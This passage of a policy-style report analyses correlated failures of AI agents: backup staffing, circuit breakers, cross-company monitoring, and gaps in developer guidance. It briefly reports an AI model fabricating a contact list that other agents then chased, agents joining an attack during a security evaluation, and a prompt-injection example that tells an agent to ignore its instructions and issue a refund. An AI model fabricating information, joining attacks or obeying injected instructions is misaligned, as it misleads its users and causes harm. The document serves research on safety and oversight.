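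*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a study by Cemri and colleagues, who collected more than 1,600 task records from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They identified 14 types of failure and grouped them into three broad categories. One category, inadequate checking of results, includes errors that spread along a chain of agents. They concluded that better models alone would not fix all of these problems, because many came from how people had organized the agents.

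Both studies looked at agents that a developer had combined for a common task. Agents from separate companies could also affect each other without any developer planning it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical electricity market in which trading agents follow each other and make prices swing. Because this is not an experiment, it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how likely such swings are.

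### How theoretical is the risk?

Early in 2026, *How are AI agents used?* called certain structural risks mostly theoretical. These include many financial agents causing a bank run by withdrawing money at once, and agents flooding emergency phone lines meant for people.

The study also found a new source of shared flaws. The share of new servers supplying tools to agents that developers created with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Over that period, Claude Code helped with 69% of the servers for which the study detected an AI co-author. If Claude Code tends to make a particular security mistake, that mistake could appear in tools that many unrelated agents use.

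Most of the newer research is on how models behave in tests and simulations. It makes the mechanism more credible, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but it doesn't show that those mistakes have harmed large numbers of people at once. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents communicated with each other and took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a security evaluation, according to METR, an organization that tests AI models. Collective failures of agents are therefore no longer purely theoretical, though an attack by one developer's agents is very different from a bank run or an industry-wide failure.

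Older technology has already produced failures on that scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Kleinberg and Raghavan also quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar ways of assessing credit failed together when economic conditions changed. Neither case involved AI agents, but agents also depend on software updates and on methods that many companies share.

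Leaderboards could easily collect better data on shared mistakes because they already give many models the same questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that they continuously track which models make the same errors. This would help a company choose a second model that fails on different tasks from its first. Leaderboard data would not show how often agents at different companies fail on the same day. Measuring that would require companies to share dated records of their failures.

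## Fallbacks and monitoring when many agents fail at once

A company doesn't need to know how often agents elsewhere fail together to prepare for all of its own agents failing at once. But it has to pay for backup staff or systems that will be idle most of the time. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot normally fails in 1% of cases and which has only a few staff to handle them. If every copy of the chatbot fails at once, loan approvals stop.

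### Why spare staff look wasteful

Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 applications a day and fails on ten of them on average, and the staff can handle 20 failures a day. If failures are independent, the number exceeds 20 on only about one day in 670, and then usually by just one or two.

A second chatbot fails in 0.9% of cases on ordinary days, but each day it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing completely.

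| | Independent failures | Rare collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 9.99 |
| Failures on an ordinary day | About 10 | About 9 |
| Failures on a bad day | 21 or 22 | 1,000 |
| Cases nobody can handle on a bad day | 1 or 2 | 980 |

A manager cannot see the risk of a collapse from the averages. The second chatbot has a 50% chance of running for about 690 working days, almost three years, without one. During that time, more than half of the staff's capacity goes unused. Cutting that capacity from 20 cases to 15 would save money and still leave enough for about 98% of ordinary days.

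The cut would also make almost no difference in a collapse, because 985 cases would go unhandled instead of 980. The manager is right that the extra staff won't save the company, but it is a mistake to count either staffing level as a fallback for a total failure.

Recovery could take months. If staff can handle 20 cases a day and nine new failures arrive daily, they have time for 11 old cases a day, so they would need about 89 working days to clear the other 980. After a simple outage, the chatbot could process most of the backlog itself. But if it had spent the day approving bad loans, people might have to check every decision.

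Keeping enough staff to handle every case when the agents fail would be very expensive. If one person handles 20 cases a day and costs $300 a day, the company would need 49 more people. Over 1,000 days they would cost $14.7 million and, on average, be needed for one collapse, which comes to $15,000 for each application they handle during it. It would make more sense to let loan applicants wait, but a service like an emergency line may need costly reserves because its callers can't wait.

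Ten lenders could share the 49 people. If their chatbots failed on different days, the cost per rescued application would fall to about $1,500. But if all ten ran on the same model and failed together, the shared staff could handle only 980 of the 9,800 leftover cases. Each lender's emergency plan might look sound by itself, and only someone who saw all ten plans, such as a banking regulator, would notice that they relied on the same people.

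### Losing the skill to take over

Staff can take over only work they still know how to do. Shavit and colleagues worry that if agents entirely replace people in some tasks, human expertise may fade until society depends on the agents and is stuck with their faults. They offer no evidence for this, but the mechanism is plausible. A loan officer who has spent three years handling only the unusual cases a chatbot got wrong may be slow at assessing an ordinary application.

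In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar decline among people who supervise agents. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, and constant requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues call these mechanisms well studied, but say more cautiously that reviewers may eventually lose the skills and knowledge the job requires.

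They suggest setting aside a share of decisions for people to make, which keeps staff in practice and also produces training data for AI systems. If the loan company set aside 5% of its applications, its staff would have 50 more cases to decide each day, and it would need two or three more people, at a cost of about $750 a day. This would barely reduce the backlog after a collapse, but the company would still have people who could pick out urgent cases and train temporary workers.

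Reid and colleagues also propose testing reviewers by slipping known errors into their work. The company can compare what they catch under a normal workload with what careful reviewers catch when they have enough time. A lender could repeat the test every year to see whether its staff were getting worse, but a decline wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because a heavier workload or harder cases could also explain it. To show that AI was the cause, researchers would have to measure how well the same people worked without AI before and after they began using it routinely, and compare them with similar people who never used it.

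### Agents too costly to switch off

A company that has lost the skill to do a job by hand may keep a faulty agent running because stopping it would be worse. In Section 4.7 of the white paper, Shavit and colleagues compare this to the global banking system and the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very serious consequences. They ask how likely agents are to become this hard to shut down, perhaps without anyone intending it, and what the warning signs might be.

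For a single agent, the main suggestion in OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" is to prepare the fallback before the agent starts work. An agent arranging a five-person meeting might stop after sending two invitations, so it should have a script ready to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. Fallbacks are harder to prepare for longer chains of actions. Winding down a complicated job might itself take an agent, which could fail for the same reason if it ran on the same model.

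If the user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the data-center operator could. Shavit and colleagues suggest that some shutdowns might be automatic, like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices drop by a set amount. One possible trigger is a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts.

The loan company could set a breaker to stop the chatbot after 30 failures in a day. Ordinary failures would almost never trip it. A collapse would trip it after 30 applications, and the other 970 applicants would get a delay instead of a possible wrong decision. But the breaker works only if the company detects failures as they happen, and three-quarters of the failures in the *MAESTRO* tests were silent.

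A breaker that stopped the agents at every lender would also leave all the lenders short of staff on the same day. That may be tolerable when the work can wait, as most loan applications can. It could be disastrous in a hospital. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down a malfunctioning agent during a life-threatening emergency may do more harm than good. They also ask how to prevent people who can shut down agents from doing so when the activity is harmless.

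### Spotting a failure that no single company can see

The white paper called for visibility and monitoring across the ecosystem of agents but didn't say how to provide them. Six months later, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) described three ways to do so. Shavit was among those who gave feedback on the paper.

Agent identifiers show whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. A deployer could attach an identifier to an agent's request to a bank, for example. The identifier could link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's underlying model, the model's test results, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. If agents suddenly misbehaved at several banks, the cards could help investigators check whether those agents shared a model.

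Real-time monitoring flags problems as they happen. Deployers would share this work with the services that agents use. Nobody has to store the agents' activity, which matters to businesses that don't want a supplier to keep their secrets. A monitor can also combine information about many agents. Fast transfers that may be harmless from one agent could crash a market if a huge number of agents made them, so the monitor could raise an alarm when their collective activity passed a threshold. Real-time monitoring would miss harms that nobody can recognize right away.

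Activity logs help with those slower harms. They record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, so investigators can later work out what happened. Researchers could also combine logs to study how a malfunction spreads through a network. To trace delayed effects, companies might have to keep the logs long after the agents stop running.

Pooling even simple data could reveal faults that a single company might miss. Suppose 100 lenders use the same chatbot, and a subtle fault raises the number of failures at each from ten a day to 15. Each lender would have little reason for alarm, because it would see 15 or more failures on about one day in 12 even without the fault. Together, the lenders would see 1,500 failures a day instead of 1,000. If their ordinary failures were independent, that would be almost 16 standard deviations above normal. Each lender would only have to share its daily count and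 the version of the model, not any information about applicants.

Somebody would still have to collect the counts. A developer that runs the model for all 100 lenders may see every request, but it can't necessarily tell that a loan decision was wrong. Each lender may find out later, but only about its own cases. An industry body or regulator could combine the counts, although competing lenders might hesitate to reveal how often their systems fail.

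More detailed monitoring raises serious privacy concerns. Shavit and colleagues warn that people might censor themselves if they knew someone was watching their agents, and that authoritarian governments could use the monitoring for centralized control. Chan and colleagues (2024) add that once agents handle much of a person's business, information about the agents is close to information about the person. The problem gets worse if monitoring extends to agents that people run themselves on rented computers, because a few companies dominate that market and watching all their customers would amount to watching much of society.

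Identifiers could even make correlated failures more likely. If banks accepted agents only from a few certified deployers, users would feel pressure to switch to those deployers, and more of the economy would depend on the same systems. The 2024 paper suggests making identifiers easy to get outside the big deployers, citing Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. An identifier service that every bank required would also become shared infrastructure, so the banks would need a plan for outages.

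These objections are a good reason to start with daily counts and to collect more only where the risk is high. Chan and colleagues also favor limiting data collection according to risk. They suggest that voluntary standards could show which measures work before any become law, and they don't advocate adopting their proposals immediately.

### Closing channels and undoing mistakes

Monitoring can reveal a shared failure but doesn't stop it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents that would shape what agents can do. They compare making agents themselves safer to training drivers, and building these shared systems to building traffic lights and roundabouts.

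The proposal closest to a circuit breaker is an agent channel, a separate way for agents to reach an online service. If a malicious instruction were spreading between agents, a bank could close its agent channel but keep its website open, so that customers could make urgent payments themselves as a fallback. The bank could attract agents to the channel by making it faster or allowing more requests. But closing it would not stop agents that used the ordinary website, and the more easily agents can use websites built for people, the less reason they have to use a separate channel.

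Rollbacks would undo an agent's mistakes, much as banks already reverse fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that merchants may resist, since they can't plan well if customers' agents cancel orders unpredictably. Users might also watch their agents less carefully if they could reverse any mistake, so the paper suggests insurance with premiums or deductibles. Rollback requests also have to be checked, and a bank staffed to check a few a day would face the loan company's problem if thousands arrived at once.

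The 2025 paper also proposes ways for people and agents to report incidents, perhaps confidentially, as in aviation. Existing AI reporting systems were limited, and no government or company had committed to respond to reports in the broader ones run by civil society groups. A year later, Reid and colleagues found that the public databases still mostly covered harms that had already become public. No database collects the subtler failures that companies regularly discover in their own agents, although reports of them could give early warning of a fault that many agents share.

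Proposals that need wide agreement are harder to adopt. A company can gain from rollbacks within its own systems even if nobody else has them, but an identifier is useful only if others recognize it. Some of the necessary pieces already exist:

| Proposal | Who would act | Main costs | What already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Deployers, with services requiring them | Loss of privacy, and organizations to issue and check them | Logins link people to many services, but in 2025 there was no comparable system between agents |
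| Real-time monitoring | Deployers and services | Running the monitor, and handling its alarms | Many deployers and data-center companies monitor their own systems |
| Activity logs | Deployers and tool providers | Storage, analysis and privacy | Some software for building agents logs certain actions, and AIUC-1, a standard for agents, requires logs |
| Circuit breakers | Deployers and data-center operators | Interrupted work and false alarms | Stock markets have them, and banks freeze suspicious accounts |
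| Agent channels | Online services | Building and running a separate interface | Developers have started building browsers and protocols for agents |
| Rollbacks | Services such as banks and online shops | Less certainty for merchants, and staff to check requests | Banks can reverse fraudulent payments |

Most of these are tools that one company uses on its own systems. They could support monitoring across companies, but they don't provide it.

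### Different models, staged updates and drills

Deployers can take some precautions without cooperating with other companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that they check which of their agents share a model, training data or style of instructions, and consider using a wider variety. The drawback is that an alternative model may perform worse.

Suppose the loan company sends half its applications to a second model that fails in 2% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the first. It would have 14 or 15 failures on an ordinary day instead of nine, or about 5,500 more over 1,000 days. If each model had its own one-in-1,000 daily chance of collapse, the company could expect two collapses affecting 500 applications each over that period, instead of one affecting 1,000. Using two models would make the worst day less severe without reducing the total number of applications affected by collapses. That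 could be worthwhile if the company could borrow enough staff to handle 500 cases but not 1,000.

The company would do better to keep the weaker model on standby, using its best model every day and switching only when that model broke down. The standby would then fail on about 20 of the 1,000 applications, roughly what the staff can handle. The company would have to test the standby regularly, and it wouldn't help if the same outage or malicious input disabled both models.

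Agents from different developers can still spread one another's mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while working with other developers' agents in AI Village, a public experiment. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as evidence that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues conclude that using different models can limit such a chain of errors but not reliably prevent it. They also recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished the empty file from a real list.

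Staged updates can limit the damage from a faulty new version. The developer or deployer gives the update to a small share of users first, and to everyone else only if it works. Suppose the loan company tries a new version on 1% of its applications and the version fails completely. It would cause ten failures on top of the usual nine, which the staff could just about manage. A trial on 10% of applications would cause 100 failures. The fault in CrowdStrike's 2024 update would have shown up quickly in a small first stage. Staging doesn't help with faults that appear only months later, and it delays urgent security fixes for most users.

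Failure drills let a company test its fallback without waiting years for a collapse. Reid and colleagues describe tests in which a company makes some agents unavailable, delays their answers or corrupts their results, and then measures whether the whole system contains the fault or makes it worse. The loan company could switch off its chatbot for an hour. In an eight-hour day, about 125 applications would arrive during that hour, and the staff would get through two or three. A manager who had seen only averages would then see a backlog of more than 120 cases. The chatbot could clear them once it was back, so applicants would face only a short delay.

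The drill could also test whether staff have the authority to act. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause an agent, withdraw its access to tools or switch to manual work. They also propose limiting how much each reviewer has to check. If the work exceeds that limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more people. The loan company would therefore need to decide in advance what to do when case 21 arrives.

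### Who should act

Reid and colleagues assign responsibility according to how far a company's control extends. A company that governs every agent in a system can apply all the relevant controls itself. When several companies' agents meet under shared rules, for example in an online marketplace, each company controls only its own agents, so the rules have to provide for measures such as joint tests. On the open internet there is no central authority, and protection depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure.

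This division is useful for correlated failures because a company often can't tell whether its partners use the same model. Reid and colleagues note that the company would need an agreement requiring its partners to disclose this. A marketplace operator could therefore require every company to name the model behind its agents and join a yearly failure drill. That would be a recommended practice like the seven in the white paper.

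Reid and colleagues point governments to gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but they don't recommend policies. They also don't prescribe controls for companies, because the right controls depend on how much harm a failure could do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) treats "societal resilience", or preparing society for failures and misuse, as a separate area of research because growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention is not enough. Its priorities include monitoring groups of agents, testing how agents behave together and building systems to identify agents. The more than 100 contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who took part as individuals.

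An accompanying report on agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, multi-agent stability and the ability to interrupt an agent. It describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, none of which can make agents reliable alone. In the report, governments mainly fund research, support standards and help coordinate internationally. The report describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it does not specify who should pay for a fallback.

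Casper and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A competitor can save money by skipping the loan company's standby model and drills, just as it can by skipping careful testing in an adoption race. A financial regulator could remove that advantage by requiring every lender to prove with a drill how long it could operate without its agents.

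## What later agent guidance says about collective effects

Most companies will base their failure drills on advice from the developers of their agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published a lot of this advice since 2023. Almost all of it is about keeping one company's agents under control, and it rarely covers adoption races, job losses, the balance between attackers and defenders, or many agents failing together.

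### Seven documents and four effects

The comparison below covers guidance that one of these three developers published after December 2023 on how to build, deploy or use agents safely. Research papers by the developers' staff are a separate case because they have different readers.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) are mainly for engineers, while OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* is for managers. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) advise companies that develop agent products. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) sets out principles that the company itself tries to follow. In March 2026, Anthropic answered questions about agent security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the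 US standards agency NIST. A month later it described its approach for a wider audience in *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

The selection leaves out some guidance, including Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems and OpenAI's July 2026 post on long-horizon models, so the results apply to these seven documents and not to the whole industry.

Each document gets one of four codes for each effect. For example, correlated failures are coded "absent" if the document doesn't bring them up, "mentioned" if it warns that many agents may fail together, and "explained" if it adds that the agents may share a faulty model. If it tells deployers to test a standby on a different model, the code is "practice", because the document gives a named party something to do.

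An action counts as a practice only if the document connects it to the collective effect. Otherwise almost any security control would qualify, since a sandbox that contains one faulty agent also helps when 1,000 agents fail. "Near miss" means that a document does not address an effect but comes close, for example by giving relevant advice for another reason.

| Document | Adoption races | Labor and unequal access | Offense and defense | Correlated failures |
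|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's white paper (2023), for comparison | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| Anthropic, *Building effective agents* (2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
| OpenAI, *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
| Díaz and colleagues (2025) | Absent | Absent | Near miss | Near miss |
| Anthropic, framework (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
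| OpenAI, *A business leader's guide* (undated) | Near miss | Near miss | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, answers to CAISI (2026) | Mentioned | Near miss | Explained | Explained |
| Anthropic, *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss |

Of the 28 codes given to the seven later documents, 25 record an effect as absent, and 11 of those are near misses. The other three are all for Anthropic's answers to CAISI. No document is coded "practice" for any effect.

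When a guidance document omits an effect, its readers get no advice on that effect. The company may still address it elsewhere, as OpenAI does with its cyber thresholds and Anthropic with its economic index. Readers also can't tell from the omission whether the writers considered the subject and left it out or never thought of it.

Some of these omissions are more significant than others. *Building effective agents* is an engineering post about how to arrange calls to a language model, so no one would expect it to discuss unemployment. OpenAI's guide for business leaders has a long chapter on preparing staff to work with agents, where a warning about job losses would fit naturally. Anthropic wrote its answers to CAISI in response to a government's questions about security, which partly determined what it covered.

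### Advice about one agent at a time

OpenAI's guide for engineers recommends several layers of guardrails, starting with data privacy and content safety. It also recommends rating each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the agent can use it to change data, undo the change or spend money. A high rating can trigger an extra check or a request for human approval.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an attacker sends an agent a message to make it ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Several checks examine the message before the agent can act, but two of them run on versions of the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so a message that gets past one may well get past the other. The fixed rules in the example, such as a list of banned phrases, don't have this weakness, though an attacker can get around them by rewording the message. OpenAI recommends layering guardrails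 because one alone is unlikely to be enough, but it doesn't discuss how to choose guardrails that fail for different reasons.

OpenAI also suggests using different models for different tasks, for reasons of cost and speed. It recommends that an agent that keeps failing hand the task to a person. This is sound for occasional failures, but the guide has no advice on how many people should be ready or what they should do if every agent hands over its work at once. OpenAI also recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent’s reliability grows". That is reasonable for one agent, but it also means that fewer people will have recent practice when they have to take over.

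Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends the simplest system that works, which may mean using no agent. A company that followed this advice would be less likely to join an adoption race, although Anthropic's reasons are cost, speed and complexity. The post also warns that errors can compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. But this compounding happens within a single agent's work and doesn't depend on other agents.

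The post comes closest to discussing correlated failures when it describes voting, in which a model does the same task several times and the developer compares the results. For instance, several prompts could each ask a model to look for security flaws in a piece of code. The post has no warning that the votes may be correlated. If they were as strongly correlated as the same-model forecasters in the prediction-market experiment (0.68), five votes would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. The correlation may be much lower for code review, but a developer would have to measure it to know how much protection the extra votes bring. The copy now online names Claude models released after the original post, but it still has no such warning.

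Anthropic's 2025 framework has five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with human values, privacy and security. Its examples are about an agent and the people it works for. For example, an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions should get approval before it cancels any. The framework cites the "rapid implementation" of agents as a reason for developers to make them safe, but doesn't discuss why companies are adopting them so quickly.

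Díaz and colleagues focus on the risks that agents will take harmful or unintended actions or reveal private data. They want every agent to have a known human controller, limited powers and observable actions. They also recommend software outside the AI model that checks each action against fixed rules. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. This rule would have blocked the purchase of the $2,000 ticket in Shavit's version of the plane ticket story.

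The same rule would miss a problem that builds across many users. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy $90 of the same medicine in one morning. Each purchase is too small to need confirmation, but together the agents spend $900,000 and may leave none for anyone else. Díaz and colleagues expect companies to run "fleets" of agents, but their controls apply to each agent separately. The central logs they also recommend could help a company notice such a pattern among its own agents.

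Later agent guidance comes close to discussing the offense-defense balance when it argues that AI-based defenses make attacks on agents harder and more expensive, but it doesn't address how much cheaper attacks become when attackers have agents too.

### What managers learn about their staff

OpenAI's guide for business leaders opens with survey figures. According to PwC, 79% of senior executives say their companies already use agents, and according to PagerDuty, 86% expect to have agents in operation by 2027. The guide then says that now is the time to experiment and that starting now will make it easier to adapt.

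Figures like these could add to the pressure in an adoption race, where firms hurry because they suspect their rivals are hurrying. News that most companies already have agents strengthens that suspicion, even though it doesn't show how well those companies tested their agents.

OpenAI's guide recommends guardrails, human review and comparison with how people did the work before. Starting early could also leave more time for testing. But the guide gives managers who already fear falling behind another reason to hurry, and it doesn't warn them about what can go wrong when everyone hurries.

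In the guide, OpenAI expects employees to spend less time producing work and more time reviewing it. Suppose eight people each spend eight hours a day writing reports. If agents take over the writing and each person needs two hours to review the results, the team has 48 spare hours a day. OpenAI expects people to use that time for judgment, strategy and creativity. The guide doesn't mention that an employer could instead cut six jobs and produce the same number of reports.

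The guidance has one useful suggestion for junior staff, which is that managers pair newer employees with experienced ones to review an agent's output together, so that the newer employees learn what good work looks like. Faster learning would make juniors more valuable to the firm, as in Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring, but pairing takes up senior employees' time and can help only the juniors the company still hires.

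OpenAI's reasons for pairing are better output and better judgment. It does not connect pairing to the loss of entry-level work, so pairing does not count as a practice here.

### Anthropic's answers to CAISI

Anthropic's answers have more on collective effects than the other six documents combined. Anthropic writes that, for companies that connect agents to outside services, the "incentive structure right now rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that the field has no agreed standard for what is secure enough. As a result, some connections give agents far more access than they need or expose them to unchecked text from strangers.

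Elsewhere in the same answers, Anthropic says that market incentives are broadly aligned with better security. The two statements may describe different markets. Banks and other large customers often refuse to buy an agent without security guarantees, so their suppliers have to provide them. Someone who adds a free calendar tool to an agent at home doesn't have that bargaining power. If that is right, the pressure to skip checks should be strongest where customers are small or can't judge security.

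Anthropic advises people to try tools from outside its reviewed directory in a sandbox before giving them real data. It also wants NIST to describe secure default settings, good vetting and reasonable user expectations. It argues that shared security tests could start a "race to the top" by letting customers compare products, which a firm would need in order to profit from being careful.

A second incentive problem concerns agents that browse the web. If websites block 30% of agents that identify themselves but only 5% of those that pass for human visitors, a developer that labels its agents honestly has a worse product than one that doesn't. Both then have a reason to hide that their agents are not human. Anthropic calls this a "race to the bottom" and wants NIST to encourage identity standards that let website owners decide how agents may use their sites, without an intermediary that blocks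 agents or charges them by default. The incentive is real, though Anthropic sells browsing agents and would gain from easier access.

Anthropic also argues against strict rules on the grounds that they could give an advantage to companies and countries that care less about security. That may be true, but the same reasoning keeps an adoption race going, because each participant can point to someone less careful.

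Anthropic says that most criminals still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents. It expects this to change as companies give agents more valuable data and wider powers. The number of users also matters, because each new adopter makes attacks on all the others slightly more worthwhile. Suppose an attacker can spend $50,000 developing a trick that works on 1% of companies with agents and brings in $10,000 from each victim. If 100 companies use agents, the attacker can expect one victim and a $40,000 loss. If 1,000 companies do, the attacker can expect ten victims and a $50,000 profit from the same trick.

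Anthropic's discussion covers only attacks on agents. It leaves out the use of AI as an offensive tool because NIST deals with that elsewhere, so it does not address the white paper's main concern, which is agents that help attackers break into ordinary computer systems.

Anthropic also explains how one compromised agent can mislead others. A main agent might ignore a suspicious instruction on a web page but accept the same instruction in a report from its assistant agent. Because agents write to each other in ordinary language, software can't easily check their messages for errors, and a single compromise can spread. Anthropic doesn't mention shared models, the other main cause of correlated failure.

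It advises NIST not to prescribe how agents should protect themselves from each other, since companies are still trying out very different designs and an early rule could lock in a poor one. Some of these designs also reduce the danger by keeping untrusted content in a separate agent. This is a fair argument against mandating a particular design, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to test whether their own design keeps a failure from spreading.

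Anthropic reports that its staff are roughly two to three times as productive as a year earlier and often work outside their specialties. For instance, designers write software, and lawyers write scripts for testing AI models. This fits the hope expressed in the white paper that agents would spread expertise. But the answers don't cover job losses or what happens to people whose skills become less scarce, such as those who used to write these scripts.

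A more generous reader might reasonably give this document a "practice" code for adoption races, because Anthropic wants NIST to act on a problem that comes from rewarding speed. A stricter reader might call all three positive codes near misses, because the passages concern tool makers rather than adopters, attacks on agents rather than attacks that use them, and failures that spread through connected agents rather than across an industry. Neither reader would find a recommended practice on labor.

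### Near misses that could become practices

In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic asks companies, standards bodies and governments for shared benchmarks, more published evidence about how people use agents, and open standards. The main purpose of these measures is to make agents secure and reliable. Anthropic mentions work only in the paper's last sentence, where it predicts that agents will reshape how people do it.

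The post comes close to discussing correlated failures in its argument for open standards. Anthropic says that an open protocol lets developers build security into shared infrastructure once instead of fixing each product separately. This is an advantage, but a flaw in the protocol would also reach every product that uses it. Anthropic created the widely used Model Context Protocol, and a serious flaw in it could affect many companies' agents at once.

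Several pieces of existing advice would need only a small addition to address a collective effect:

| Existing advice | Main reason given | What would make it a practice for a collective effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use different models for different tasks (OpenAI) | Cost and speed | Deployers also test whether the models make different mistakes |
| Hand failed tasks to a person (OpenAI) | Better service and fewer errors | Deployers set a limit for each person and plan for the cases beyond it |
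| Pair newer staff with senior reviewers (OpenAI) | Better work and judgment | Employers also keep entry-level jobs open and record how many they offer |
| Share incident data with NIST's help (Anthropic) | Companies learn faster | Reports include the date and the model, so NIST can look for a common cause |
| Compare agents on shared benchmarks (Anthropic) | Companies now use their own unverified tests | Deployers publish the results before putting an agent to work |

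The first two would be easiest to adopt because a deployer can carry them out alone and benefits directly. The third costs an employer money that a competitor can save. The last two work only if many companies take part, although a large customer could require published test results before buying.

### Where Google DeepMind took the effects up

These seven documents give a misleading picture of what AI developers have written about society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study published four months after the white paper, devotes a whole part to the subject. Most of the 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and one of them, Allan Dafoe, had also co-written the essay on structural risk that the white paper cites. The study defines an "advanced AI assistant" as an agent that people can talk to in ordinary language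 and that plans and carries out actions for them.

The part on society has chapters on cooperation, access, misinformation, economic impact, the environment and evaluation. On cooperation, Gabriel and colleagues warn that poor coordination could lead to collective action problems, such as an adoption race. They also think cooperative assistants might find agreements that people would have missed. The chapter on the economy covers AI's effects so far, the likely effects of assistants and the policy implications.

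The chapter on access is much more specific than the white paper's few lines on differential adoption. It covers people who can't use an assistant at all, perhaps because they have no internet connection. It also covers people whose assistant works less well in their language, and people whom a system actively harms, for example by wrongly denying them a welfare payment.

People may not notice that they have been disadvantaged. A job applicant whose assistant made a mistake can't easily tell whether the employer turned them down because of it or because someone else was better. The disadvantage can also grow as other people adopt the technology. If a hospital takes bookings only through AI assistants, a patient without one can't make an appointment. Once enough organizations do the same, people can't realistically opt out of using an assistant.

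Gabriel and colleagues say that both developers and the organizations that adopt assistants are responsible for assessing and reducing these risks. Developers should consult the groups they might otherwise overlook, and adopters should find out how an assistant's weaknesses will affect clients who already struggle to access a service.

They also recommend a method called "design for the margins", which starts with the people who face the greatest risk and have the least protection. Designers study the legal and social problems those people face, build the product around their needs, and then extend what they learn to everyone else. For example, the designers of a dating app for LGBTQ people might begin with users in countries where their sexuality is a crime.

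This meets the standard for a recommended practice because it assigns actions to named parties. An investigator could ask a hospital which groups of patients it had tested its assistant with. Developers' staff therefore did not drop all the collective effects after 2023, but the effects mostly disappeared from the advice that these companies give to the people who buy and build agents.

Suppose the hospital wants an agent to book its appointments. It would learn from Díaz and colleagues to limit what the agent can reach, ask for confirmation before critical actions and keep a log. It would learn from Gabriel and colleagues to check whether the agent understands patients who speak little English, and to think about those who can't use it. If it read only Díaz and colleagues, it could end up with a secure agent that shuts some patients out. Its software team is far more likely to read a short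 security paper than a book on ethics. Publishing recommendations in a research paper also doesn't commit Google to passing them on.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, also discusses agents that trade with each other. It calls a set of linked markets for such agents a "sandbox economy". Its "permeability" is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. Suppose agents bid against each other for delivery slots and the price triples in a minute. In a highly permeable market, shoppers would pay the new price at once. A limit on how fast prices can rise would make the market less permeable and give people time to find out what went wrong.

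The paper argues that such guardrails must be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. This concern is much broader than one agent's permissions and calls for technical and legislative frameworks that a company buying a purchasing agent could not provide for itself.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced up to $10 million for research, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, and with support from Google.org. The announcement says that most safety tests examine models in isolation and that nobody has adequate tools to predict or monitor how large groups of agents behave. It invites proposals on realistic test environments, how networks of agents fail or become unstable, secure ways for agents to identify themselves, and how to monitor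 groups of agents and limit collective harm.

That is a substantial response to correlated failures, and like OpenAI's 2023 invitation to study the indirect impacts of agents, it was addressed to researchers. Google DeepMind also published a paper for policymakers that month. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, that paper covers security for single agents, groups of agents and the wider ecosystem. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some problems that arise among agents and others to "fall through the gaps".

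## Why the effects were named but given no practices

Shavit and colleagues gave some reasons for offering only brief pointers on the four collective effects. Other explanations are inferences from who wrote the later guidance, who reads it and who profits from agents. Several could be true at once, but each would lead us to expect something different.

| Explanation | Basis | What we would expect if it were the main reason |
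|---|---|---|
| Accountability needs a party that broke a standard | Stated | Practices wherever one party could have acted |
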